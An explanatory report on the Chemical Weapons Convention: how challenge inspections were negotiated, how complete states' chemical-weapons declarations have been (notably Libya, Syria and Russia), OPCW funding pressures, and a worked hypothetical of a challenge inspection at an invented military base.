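In the second half of 1987 the Soviet Union announced that it would accept compulsory challenge inspections at all facilities. It went further than the British had asked and accepted the American concept with some reservations. Two years later the American representative in Geneva called the American and Soviet positions on challenge inspection "identical".

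The negotiators still disagreed about what should happen if the host offered an alternative to full access and the state that had requested the inspection refused it. Most Western and socialist states thought full access should then go ahead. A second group, with some support from China and India, wanted to let the inspectors decide. Some non-aligned states wanted to refer the dispute to the Executive Council. Supporters of the other two solutions feared that the Council would delay or would decide on political grounds.

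### What the trial inspections found

In 1988 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on voluntary national trials of the inspection procedures, and many countries reported their results the following year. Those trials took place mostly in the chemical industry and tested routine inspection, so they provided little evidence about protecting military secrets. Trials of challenge inspection addressed that problem more directly. Canada and the Netherlands held one jointly, and the conference received their report in January 1991.

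Britain held trial challenge inspections at government facilities, mainly to find ways of protecting national security and intelligence information. John Walker of the British Foreign Office described the lessons at a workshop recorded in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002). The main lesson was that owners can give inspectors some form of access to even the most sensitive building. The access can be limited, but staff have to prepare the site carefully.

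Other lessons concerned how the hosts behaved. Showing inspectors everything in a building that held no secrets made them more willing to believe the hosts elsewhere. When staff did not know an answer, it was better to find out than to guess. Hosts could also be too helpful, because inspectors became suspicious when they felt that someone was leading them. Walker advised inspectors to follow paper trails, look for anomalies and ask the hosts to explain them.

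The British exercises support managed access over outright refusal. However, Tucker gives no dates for them, so they are better evidence of how secrets can survive an inspection than of what persuaded delegates in 1992. Some of the other national trials he mentions included OPCW representatives, so they must have come after the negotiations. The trials used teams of roughly ten people, but Tucker notes that a large military or industrial site could need many more, which raises organisational problems that the trials did not examine.

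### The American retreat and the 1992 text

In July 1991 the United States gave up "anytime, anywhere" inspections and joined Australia, Britain and Japan in a proposal that let the host negotiate the boundary of the site and limit what inspectors saw inside. The usual explanation is that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies feared inspectors would expose secret programmes unrelated to chemical weapons. The fear was probably not new, but it had mattered less while the Soviet Union was certain to refuse such inspections. After 1987 American officials had to plan for foreign inspectors at their own most secret sites.

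Some Western delegations, which had defended the stricter rule for years, resisted the proposal as too weak. It also met resistance from states that had never liked challenge inspection. In 1989 Bernauer counted Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China among those reluctant to support such inspections, partly because a request for one amounts to an accusation.

The 1992 text was a compromise between the two sides. As the Americans had first proposed, no site is exempt from inspection and no state may refuse one. In return, the host state has up to about five days before inspectors enter the site, and may use managed access to limit where they go once inside. Masahiko Asada, a Japanese professor of international law, describes this in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, eds., 2006) as the result of balancing verification against the protection of secrets. He cites experts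 who think the delay is tolerable because modern equipment can find traces of chemical agents in a reaction vessel even after thorough cleaning. If they are right, the limits on where inspectors may go matter more than the delay.

The conference reached agreement on 3 September 1992 (*Agreement to Ban Protection, Use & Stockpiling of Chemical Weapons Is Reached*, International Enforcement Law Reporter, 1992). By 15 April 1997, two weeks before the treaty took effect, 162 states had signed it and 74 had ratified it, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (1997).

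### Why governments accepted the exposure

The total ban made declarations easier to accept. A list of depots is most dangerous to a state that plans to keep relying on the weapons inside them. Under the CWC, states had to empty those depots anyway, so the list would lose most of its military value within about ten years. The ban also applied equally to every state that joined. In his introduction to Thakur and Haru's volume, Ramesh Thakur contrasts this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few countries keep weapons that it forbids to the rest. He thinks the equal terms encouraged more states to join.

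The evidence that chemical weapons were losing their military value is more mixed. Thakur, writing more than a decade after the negotiations, argues that they are hard to store, transport and disperse, that an army needs large amounts of them, and that they have never decided the outcome of a war. But in the 1980s Iran suffered repeated chemical attacks in its war with Iraq, and the United States began assembling new binary artillery shells in December 1987. Neither suggests that governments thought the weapons were useless.

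But much of what the two largest owners would have to declare was already surplus. Congress had ordered most of the older American stock, around 80 to 90 per cent of the total, to be destroyed by 1997, with or without a treaty. The Soviet Union had stopped production in 1987. These facts are stronger evidence that the old stockpiles had lost their value than that chemical weapons in general had.

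Reciprocity mattered too, above all between Washington and Moscow. In September 1989 they agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons in two stages before the multilateral treaty took effect, with inspections in the second. They had also agreed in principle to reduce their stocks to equal levels by the eighth year of destruction, so that neither would be at a disadvantage partway through. International declarations and inspections also gave smaller states their own information about compliance. Only the two superpowers had satellites good enough to be of much use in checking it, and they might not have shared what they saw.

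States were never equally exposed in practice, because those without chemical weapons had little to report in a declaration of stocks. They could still face challenge inspections of air bases or intelligence headquarters, which probably helps explain why governments settled the declarations first. A declaration reveals only what the treaty requires, while an inspector inside a military building may see other things.

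## How complete have states' declarations been?

Eight States Parties have declared stocks of chemical weapons and have destroyed almost everything they listed. At least three of them, Albania, Libya and Syria, declared weapons years after the treaty's deadline. Albania appears to have lost track of its stock after a change of regime. Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya and Bashar al-Assad's in Syria concealed weapons while international inspectors were working in both countries. Western governments accuse Russia of a similar omission, which Russia denies.

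### What states declared

States had declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons by 31 August 2025, according to a study guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA). *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) gives about 40,000 tonnes for Russia and 28,000 for the United States, together roughly 94 per cent of the total. *Chemical stockpile destruction milestone leaves lasting legacy* (Wheaton, 2026), an American military article, puts the US stock at more than 30,000 tons. The two US figures are consistent if Wheaton means short tons, which are about a tenth lighter than metric tons.

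| Possessor | What it declared | When it finished destroying it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 40,000 tonnes | September 2017 |
| United States | About 28,000 tonnes | July 2023 |
| Syria | About 1,300 tonnes in 2013, with additions in 2026 | 2016 for the chemicals declared in 2013; the 2026 additions are not finished |
| India | Just over 1,000 tonnes of sulfur mustard | 2009 |
| "A State Party" | Not public | 2008 |
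| Libya | About 25 tonnes of sulfur mustard, and a larger amount of ingredients | 2014 for the mustard, 2018 for the ingredients |
| Albania | About 16 tonnes, mostly sulfur mustard | 2007 |
| Iraq | Remnants in two damaged bunkers, quantity unknown | 2018 |

Russia and the United States both took far longer to destroy their chemical weapons than the ten years the treaty allowed, but the OPCW knew throughout what was left and where.

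States had also declared 97 production facilities by August 2025, 27 of them in Syria. Syria declared another in June 2026, which would bring the total to 98.

These totals include only what governments chose to report. Van Ham and colleagues cite an estimate that 25 states were developing chemical weapons by the 1980s, about three times the number that later declared a stock. Cheating could explain some of the difference, but some governments may have dropped their programmes before building up any weapons, others never joined the treaty, and estimates of secret programmes can be wrong. Nobody outside those governments can say how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

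### India and the unnamed possessor

In August 1992, India and Pakistan signed a joint declaration renouncing chemical weapons, and India maintained that it had none. In June 1997, within two months of the Convention taking effect, India declared a stock of sulfur mustard, although no inspector had yet visited an Indian depot and no rival had produced proof of the stock.

India could probably have kept its stock hidden for years, so its declaration is the best evidence that a duty to declare can lead a government that has lied before to tell the truth. The terms also made it fairly easy to be honest. India had ten years under the treaty to destroy the mustard agent and faced no penalty for having owned it. A false declaration would have been a new violation, and India would have had to hide the stock from then on.

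The OPCW's public documents refer to another possessor only as "a State Party", because that government asked not to be named. Specialists widely believe it is South Korea, which has never confirmed this. The treaty's confidentiality rules permit this anonymity, and other member governments can still see the declaration. If the specialists are right, South Korea declared and destroyed its chemical weapons without a national-security exemption, even though it had a strong case for one because it faced North Korea, which has never joined the treaty.

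### Late declarations by Albania and Libya

Enver Hoxha's communist government bought Albania's stock of chemicals in the 1970s and stored it in a bunker in the hills near Tirana. Communist rule ended in 1991, and the new authorities apparently did not know about the bunker. Officials found the containers at the end of 2002 and reported them to the OPCW in 2003. Albania then became the first possessor to finish destroying its declared stock.

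Nobody has shown that Albania's democratic governments meant to deceive, and they had little to gain from a few tonnes of ageing mustard agent. The omission still lasted almost six years after the treaty took effect, and Albania's good faith did not reduce the risk that the agent would be stolen from a bunker the government had forgotten.

Libya's omission looks quite different. Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that he would give up his chemical and nuclear weapons programmes, and Libya joined the Convention early in 2004. It declared mustard agent in bulk containers, ingredients for nerve agents, and more than 3,000 empty aerial bombs. It soon destroyed the bombs in front of inspectors. Other governments cited Libya as a model of voluntary disarmament.

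Rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011. Within weeks, the new authorities told the OPCW about weapons missing from the 2004 declaration, and inspectors examined them in Libya in January 2012. They confirmed that Gaddafi's government had not declared several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard. The shells held little agent compared with the declared containers, but unlike the declared mustard, they were ready to fire. Libya had declared thousands of empty bombs in 2004, so it is unlikely to have forgotten loaded shells, and concealment is by far the most likely explanation.

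The OPCW had been inspecting Libya's declared sites for seven years by then.

### Syria under Assad

Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013, about three weeks after rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from 281 to 1,729, according to van Ham and colleagues. Associated Press (2026) reported that Assad joined to ward off threatened air strikes. His government declared 26 locations and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2014, during the civil war, a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations removed the chemicals for destruction abroad.

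That year the OPCW also formed the Declaration Assessment Team, a group of its own specialists, to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. The team studied documents, took samples and interviewed people who had worked in the programme. It then questioned Syrian officials in rounds of talks. Where Syria's answers did not fit the evidence, the Secretariat recorded an "outstanding issue". One concerned a plant that Syria said had never made or loaded chemical weapons, but the Secretariat concluded that nerve agent had been there.

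The team's questioning led Syria to amend its declaration more than a dozen times, even though the government was uncooperative. Progress then slowed almost to a halt. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks of March 2017, declare all the weapons it still had, and resolve every outstanding issue. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights under the treaty.

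Syria could also obstruct the team by refusing its members visas. In 2021 the OPCW proposed a round of talks for May, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). Syria replied in August, suggested October, and then refused a visa to a team member who had visited repeatedly over the previous seven years. In November 2022 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that efforts to hold a 25th round were still failing. Global Issues' *‘Gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies’ continue over Syria’s chemical weapons stance* (2022) reported that Syria had also not handed over declarations and documents the team had been requesting since 2019.

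The Secretariat has recorded 26 issues with Syria's declaration since 2014, of which seven are resolved. These issues do not correspond to the 26 declared locations. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the monthly report for May.

### Syria after Assad

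Assad fell in December 2024. Two months later Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, visited Damascus. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reports that he called the visit a "reset" after "eleven years of obstruction". OPCW teams returned in March and April 2025. Nakamitsu told the Security Council that the interim authorities gave them unfettered access to sites and people, according to the United Nations' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. That June, the OPCW's new Office of Special Missions took over the Declaration Assessment Team's work.

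The Secretariat now has information that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared ones may have been involved in Syria's programme, though some may turn out to be irrelevant. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples, and they thought at least four of the sites could be declarable. In January the figure had been at least two, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

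In August 2025 inspectors sampled decayed, buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Further samples in January 2026 revealed a second agent. A cooperative government can still lose evidence when it does not fully control its territory. The Syrian army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo that Syria had already reported to the Secretariat.

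The largest find came in May 2026, when a team visited undeclared sites in Syria's central and northern coastal areas. The OPCW reported dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, Syria's representative at the OPCW gave a higher count of more than 70 bombs and rockets, and also reported hexamine, an additive in the Syrian recipe for sarin, and raw ingredients for sarin.

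In June Syria submitted three amendments to its 2013 declaration, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions, and two storage sites for what the searches had found. In August inspectors confirmed that the stored items matched the new declaration. They then verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014 (Nakamitsu's briefing in United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The bombs were empty, but they were chemical weapons under the treaty's definition and Assad should have declared them.

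The search was still producing results in November. Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, told the Conference on 24 November that at the start of the month a team had identified probable equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The OPCW's 158th monthly report, dated the same day, is listed in the catalogue of CBW Events, a documentation project, with a title that refers to "any Remnants of the Assad-Era Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme". Earlier reports had referred simply to the Syrian programme. The new wording separates the present government from the weapons, although Syria is still legally required to declare them.

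### Was it concealment?

Civil war can explain missing papers and muddled inventories, and may account for some of the 19 open issues, but it does not easily explain dozens of bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites. In September, the American delegate told the Security Council that the munitions awaiting destruction were M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, similar to those used in the chemical attacks on Khan Sheikhoun in 2017 and Ghouta in 2013. If she is right, Assad's government kept back the kinds of weapons its forces had used.

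Syria's new leaders have reasons to blame Assad. They wanted the OPCW to restore Syria's rights, which it did on 9 July 2026, and they are preparing to put former officials on trial. But OPCW inspectors examined the munitions themselves, so the case against Assad does not depend only on the new leaders' claims.

Russia, which had protected Assad diplomatically, maintained that the Secretariat had dragged out the Syrian case for political reasons. Its ambassador told the Security Council in September that Moscow still had "reasonable doubts" about findings against the former government, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). The May finds do not settle Russia's objections about who carried out particular attacks. On the declaration itself, the Secretariat's inspectors found undeclared munitions, which it had suspected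 for more than a decade.

Inspectors have so far found weapons faster than they have resolved questions about Syria's declaration. There were 19 unresolved issues in June 2025, and Defence24 gave the same number in September 2026. The volume of material is probably one reason for the slow progress. Foreign minister Asaad al-Shaibani said in October that Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. He also said that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed records and that landmines were slowing the work.

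### Russia and the Novichok agents

Soviet chemists secretly developed the nerve agents known as Novichok during the last decades of the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, helped expose it in the Moscow press in 1992. The Russian authorities prosecuted him for revealing state secrets but later dropped the case. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of older agents under the Convention, but no Novichok stock appears in the public record of what it declared or destroyed.

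In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok agent and blamed the Russian state. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity, but the OPCW did not say who had made it. The United States then certified that Russia was violating the Convention (U.S. State Department, 2018) and repeated the charge two years later (The Washington Times, 2020).

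Russia denies both the attack and the omission. It says it never had a programme called Novichok and that it destroyed all its chemical weapons by September 2017. Russian officials have also suggested that the poison could have come from one of several Western countries, including Britain, whose laboratories had studied such agents.

The American finding concerned the use of a nerve agent in Britain. To show that Russia's declaration was also incomplete, Russia's accusers would have to establish where and when the agent was made, and what Russia held when its declaration was due. A poisoning needs only a tiny amount, which a small laboratory could have made after 1997. In that case, the original declaration might have been accurate and the violation would have come later.

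The treaty's three schedules of chemicals made the dispute harder to settle. They did not include the Novichok agents until June 2020, so before then a laboratory that made a small amount to test gas masks did not have to report it under the Schedule 1 rules. Article III would still have required Russia to declare any stock meant as a weapon and any site used mainly to develop chemical weapons. A government could therefore argue that its work on these agents had been small, defensive and lawfully undeclared. Russia instead denies that the programme existed, which is harder to defend against Mirzayanov's account.

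In February 2026 Britain, France, Sweden and two other European countries accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a chemical weapon, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a page from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Moscow. No State Party has asked for a challenge inspection in Russia, so the OPCW has never searched a suspected Novichok site there.

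### Other declarations the United States disputes

When the US Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required the president to report every year on other members' compliance. The US State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) is the report covering 2023. The 2018 edition listed Iran, along with Russia and Syria, as a country the United States could not certify as compliant.

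The American complaint against Iran is mostly about the past. In November 2018 the American ambassador to the OPCW accused Iran of failing to declare chemical munitions that it had sent to Libya in the 1980s. American officials linked them to the filled shells that Libya's new authorities reported after Gaddafi's fall. If that link is correct, Libya's late declaration also showed that Iran's was incomplete, because the treaty requires both sender and recipient to declare past transfers. Iran, whose soldiers and civilians suffered Iraqi gas attacks in the same decade, rejects the charge.

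A year later the United States accused Myanmar of failing to declare a mustard programme from the 1980s and its production plant. Myanmar denied having any chemical weapons. Both claims could have been true, because a state with no chemical weapons must still declare a production facility, even one that has been idle for decades.

Both accusations rely largely on intelligence that the United States has not published, and no international inspection has confirmed either. They show that one well-informed member has doubts, and that the declaration system has no routine way to settle those doubts when the accused state disputes them.

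### What exposed the gaps

| Country | Kind of gap | What brought it to light | Had the government changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Late discovery | Officials found a forgotten bunker | Yes, about ten years earlier |
| Libya | Deliberate concealment | The new authorities reported the weapons | Yes, the same year |
| Syria | Deliberate concealment, and some issues still unexplained | OPCW questioning from 2014, then searches with Syrian help | Not for the suspicion; yes for the weapons |
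| Russia | Disputed scope | A whistleblower's account and poisonings abroad | The Soviet Union had fallen before the 1992 account |
| Iran and Myanmar | Disputed scope | American accusations | Libya's change of government mattered in Iran's case |

Libya's and Syria's hidden munitions were revealed only when new rulers wanted to expose what their predecessors had done. New rulers have access to the archives and former staff, can order the military to open its sites, and lose nothing by the exposure. Without the wars that removed Gaddafi and Assad, the shells and bombs might still be hidden.

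Ten years before Assad fell, the Declaration Assessment Team had shown that Syria's declaration was unreliable. It used ordinary tools such as laboratory samples, paper records and questioning, and much of its evidence came from places that Syria had declared. Inspectors could test the partial declaration, and the contradictions they found led them to ask what was missing. But they could not search an undeclared site against the government's wishes.

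Libya's case is less encouraging because its declaration was consistent enough to raise no comparable public alarm between 2004 and 2011, though Gaddafi's government was hiding less than Assad's and was not using what it hid. A state that conceals a small, separate stock and keeps its other records in order may be much harder to catch than one with a large active programme.

The known cases are also a biased sample. If incomplete declarations usually come to light only through a revolution or a poisoning, then governments that have stayed in power and not used chemical weapons will appear compliant whether or not they are. This is a reason for caution about the declared total of 72,304 tonnes, but it isn't evidence that any particular state is cheating. India's example suggests that at least some governments told the truth when they could have avoided it.

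### The money for checking

The OPCW began to run out of money just as the work in Syria was producing results. WFUNA put its 2024 budget at about €80.5 million. In early October 2026 Dallafior warned diplomats that the organisation might have to cut back core activities, including deployments to Syria, because members had not paid their dues on time. The commentary *Chemical Security Is National Security*, in Homeland Security News Wire, blamed the United States in particular. Much of the money was still unpaid in late November, when she told the Conference about the pause in operational work.

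The missions in Syria are partly protected because governments also pay into a special trust fund for them. The American delegate told the Security Council in September that the fund covered expected costs for 2026 and 2027. Britain had given more than $3.8 million to the wider effort by January 2026. Dallafior still listed the work in Syria among the activities at risk, probably because the missions also depend on staff and services that the regular budget pays for.

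Donors fund the Secretariat's work on Syria because they already know that something is wrong there. Governments are less likely to make special contributions to re-examine the declaration of a state that nobody suspects, so that work depends on ordinary dues. A forgotten bunker or a few hundred hidden shells would most likely be in one of these unsuspected states.

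## How would a challenge inspection of a military site work?

Once a State Party requests a challenge inspection, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must let them into the site, even a secret air base, within 108 hours of their landing. They may then inspect it for up to 84 hours. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (Gade, 2013) calls the mechanism the most significant part of the treaty. Gade was a chief inspector at the OPCW for nearly a decade but never had the chance to lead a challenge inspection.

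### Clarification requests

The treaty encourages, but does not require, states to ask questions before they request an inspection. Under Article IX, a state has 10 days to answer a direct question from another member (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). The state with concerns can also go through the OPCW's Executive Council, which must forward the request within 24 hours. The other state again has 10 days to reply, and the Council passes on the reply within another 24 hours.

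If the reply is inadequate, the requesting state can have the Council ask again. The Council may then call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts, who examine the available information and write a factual report. If the state is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council. It can also request a special session of the whole Conference if 60 days have passed since its original request, or sooner if it thinks the matter is urgent.

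States have used this procedure. In October 2021 the United States and 44 other countries questioned Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, according to HSToday. In 2025 Mauritania, Chad and Benin asked the Council to obtain clarification from Sudan. The Council noted Sudan's replies and kept the matter on its agenda, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).

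The Council received another request on 5 March 2026, when France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain asked it to obtain answers from Russia about Navalny's death. Germany (2026) told the Council that the case pointed to a second undeclared Russian programme, in addition to Novichok. The Council's chairperson forwarded the request the day it arrived. Russia replied on 13 March, two days before the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, exactly 60 days after the request (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). In November Britain was still making the same accusation at the Conference. The deadlines therefore produce a quick reply, but a government can meet all of them and still deny everything.

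### The request

Suppose Norvia, the invented country with the mustard depot, has a neighbour called Velland. Satellite pictures and a defector's account persuade Velland that Norvia is hiding more mustard bombs at Karsk, an air base that appears in none of its declarations. Karsk also has a highly secret signals intelligence building that has nothing to do with chemicals.

Velland may first ask the Director-General whether the Technical Secretariat is ready to act at once. It then sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. According to Part X of the Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the request must contain:

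- the state to be inspected, and the host state if the site is on another country's territory;
- the point of entry, which would normally be an airport;
- the size and type of the site;
- the suspected violation, the treaty provisions it concerns, and the information behind the suspicion;
- the name of the observer Velland wants to send.

The Director-General must acknowledge the request within an hour and check that it is complete. If something is missing, he or she helps Velland supply it.

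Velland does not have to reveal the base's location yet, as long as the Director-General can pass it to Norvia at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival. Waiting gives Norvia less time to empty the bunkers. Norvia is still unlikely to be completely surprised, because the 41 Council members learn immediately which country and what type of site Velland has in mind, and one of them may well warn Norvia.

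Velland must also draw the boundary of the area it wants inspected, which the treaty calls the requested perimeter. If possible, it gives coordinates to the nearest second, or about 30 metres on the ground. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence, so Velland cannot ask for half of a fenced compound. If the line breaks these rules, the inspectors redraw it.

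The Director-General chooses the team from a list of inspectors designated for challenge inspections. No team member may be a national of Norvia or Velland. The treaty sets no maximum size, but the team must be as small as the task allows.

### The vote to stop an inspection

If Velland submits its request at 08:00 on a Monday, the Council has until 20:00 that day to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. The site's secrecy is not one of these grounds. Neither Norvia nor Velland may take part in the decision.

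Stopping the inspection takes three-quarters of all the Council's members, which is 31 votes out of 41. If Norvia and Velland both have seats, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them vote against stopping it, abstain or stay away. (This assumes that "all its members" still means 41 when two of them cannot vote, which is the natural reading.)

The result could be very different if the Council had to approve each inspection. Under its ordinary two-thirds rule for matters of substance, Velland would need 28 votes, so 12 of the 39 members could defeat the request by abstaining. Many governments would rather not take sides between two neighbours, and their abstentions, which help the inspection go ahead under the existing rule, would block it under an approval rule.

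Delay also works in Velland's favour. If the Council argues past 20:00, it loses its power to stop the inspection. Under the treaty, its deliberations must not delay the process in the meantime, so the Secretariat can pack equipment and book flights while the ambassadors talk. If the inspection needed the Council's approval, Norvia's allies could block it by prolonging the debate.

A hostile state could use its right to request inspections to harass rivals or spy on their bases. The treaty addresses this risk mostly after the inspection, when the Council must consider whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost. This may deter a poor country more than a rich one, for which the cost would be trivial. The rules on what inspectors may see protect better against spying.

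### From the airport to the gate

The Council does not stop the inspection. Velland supplies the location, and at 08:00 on Tuesday the Director-General sends Norvia the full request. The inspectors land at 20:00, and most of the treaty's deadlines run from then.

| Hours after landing | Day and time | Latest point for |
|---|---|---|
| –12 | Tuesday 08:00 | Norvia to receive the request and the location |
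| 0 | Tuesday 20:00 | (The team lands and presents its mandate) |
| 12 | Wednesday 08:00 | Norvia to start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Wednesday 20:00 | Norvia to accept the requested perimeter or propose another |
| 36 | Thursday 08:00 | Norvia to bring the team to the perimeter |
| 108 | Sunday 08:00 | Norvia to let the team inside |
| 192 | The following Wednesday, 20:00 | The inspection to end, if the team got in at hour 108 |

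Norvia may object to the perimeter Velland has requested, perhaps because it would put inspectors with instruments 10 metres from the signals building. Norvia can then propose an alternative perimeter, which must enclose the whole of the requested one and should stay close to it. For example, the alternative might run a short, uniform distance outside the requested perimeter, with part of the requested perimeter visible from it.

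The two sides have until hour 24 to agree on a perimeter. If they fail, Norvia must still take the team to its own proposed line, where they can go on negotiating for up to 72 hours. If they still disagree, Norvia's line becomes the final perimeter. This gives Norvia time and keeps the inspectors farther from its buildings for a few days, but it must give access within Velland's original line by hour 108 in any case.

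The inspectors may check for themselves that this is the right base, using location-finding equipment and comparing what they see with landmarks on a map. Once they reach the perimeter, they may work in a band up to 50 metres wide along its outside. There they may take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples and use monitoring instruments, as long as any directional instruments point inwards.

The timetable would be much shorter if Norvia had declared Karsk as a weapons depot. The declared boundary would normally set the perimeter, and Norvia would have to bring the team there within 24 hours of landing. The team would get access after a briefing and discussion of no more than three hours. At a declared development site, such as an old weapons laboratory, managed access must begin within 12 hours of the team's arrival at the perimeter. States get the most time when a base is undeclared, even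 though undeclared sites are the main reason challenge inspections exist.

### Watching the exits

For the 24 hours between the notice on Tuesday morning and hour 12 on Wednesday morning, nobody has to record what leaves Karsk, so lorries could carry bombs away unrecorded. Norvia must then start recording vehicle exits by land, air and water, using traffic logs, photographs or video. It may do this itself until the inspectors reach the perimeter, so up to 48 hours can pass between the notice and the first independent monitoring of the exits.

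Once at the perimeter, the inspectors can log and film the exits and inspect departing vehicles. Norvia may refuse a full search of a lorry, but must then make every reasonable effort to show that the load is unrelated to Velland's suspicion. Inspectors have no right to search people, vehicles entering the site, or private passenger cars leaving it. They must not unreasonably hamper the base's normal work.

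These rules suit a search for something bulky. Moving several hundred bombs in a day would take many lorries, and Velland could be watching by satellite, but a few grams of agent would fit in an officer's car. The chemist Marc-Michael Blum thought the poison in the Navalny case had probably come from an ordinary laboratory where staff could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. The experts Asada cites were more optimistic about finding traces after a clean-up, but they were considering production equipment.

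### Managed access

Before the team goes in, Norvia's officers brief it on the layout of the base and may point out equipment, documents or areas they consider sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors then write a plan that lists the places they want to see, and the two sides negotiate how much the inspectors will see at each one.

The main rule, paragraph 41 of Part X, requires Norvia to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations on property rights or searches. Norvia may take the measures necessary to protect national security, but it may not use that right or its constitutional obligations to conceal a violation. The duty to declare contains no similar allowance for national security.

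Part X gives examples of what the host may do. In the signals building, Norvia's staff can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and turn off devices that show data. The inspectors could then walk through the rooms and see that they contain no bombs or chemical tanks, without learning whose messages Norvia intercepts. In exceptional cases, Norvia can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

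Norvia may also limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. The inspectors would learn whether there was mustard agent on a bunker floor, but not what Norvia's rocket fuel is made of. However, the analysis would miss any agent outside the schedules, as the Novichok agents were until 2020.

Another technique, random selective access, is useful where a base has many similar buildings. Suppose Karsk has 40 ammunition bunkers. Norvia can limit the inspectors to 10, but the inspectors choose which 10. If four bunkers contain mustard bombs, the inspectors have about a 70 per cent chance of opening at least one of the four, because the chance of missing them all is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30 per cent. If Norvia has put all the bombs in a single bunker, the chance of opening it is 25 per cent. The choice does not have to be random,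 so the inspectors would do better if air samples or tyre tracks gave them a reason to prefer certain bunkers.

Whenever Norvia gives inspectors less than full access to an object, building, container or vehicle, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve their concern about it by other means. If a long crate sits under a cover, Norvia might lift one corner of the cover to show that the crate holds a radar mast. If a room is too secret to enter, Norvia might let an inspector look in from the doorway.

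| At Karsk | What Norvia may withhold | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| The base itself | Free movement around it | Give access within the requested perimeter by hour 108 |
| Signals building | Papers, screens, the details of equipment | Make every reasonable effort to show that the building is unrelated to the suspicion |
| Ammunition bunkers | Entry to some of them | Let the inspectors choose which they enter, and address the suspicion about the rest |
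| Samples from inside | Analysis for anything but scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products | Negotiate which samples the team takes |
| A map of the site | Nothing that the map must show | Provide one drawn to scale, with every structure on it |

The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they think will work, and may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation. If they collect irrelevant material by accident, they may not keep it.

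If Norvia keeps one bunker locked and offers nothing in its place, the inspectors cannot force their way in and can only record the refusal. The treaty provides no judge on site to decide whether Norvia's efforts were "reasonable". An innocent government has a strong incentive to find some way to show them the bunker, and the British trials at government sites suggest that it could. But a guilty government might prefer a bad report on its cooperation to the discovery of bombs. Managed access therefore protects secrets quite well, but whether it exposes a determined cheat depends on how other governments react to a refusal.

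### The end of the inspection and the report

The 84 hours start when the team gets access to the site, and the inspection can run longer only if Norvia agrees. According to Tucker, the hours run continuously, including nights. British officials who had run trials advised inspectors to rank their targets and look first at the areas that had caused the concern. They also warned teams not to let the use of equipment dominate the mission.

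Velland's observer can accompany the team to the perimeter, enter the site as far as Norvia allows, and make recommendations, which the inspectors may ignore. He can stay in contact with Velland's embassy throughout. Norvia should normally accept him but may refuse, in which case the final report must mention the refusal.

The team has 72 hours after its return to submit a preliminary report, which goes to both states and the Council. Norvia receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and can ask the Secretariat to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The Secretariat does so where it can, but it makes the final decision. The final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection and goes to every State Party. The Secretariat keeps the detailed evidence in an appendix.

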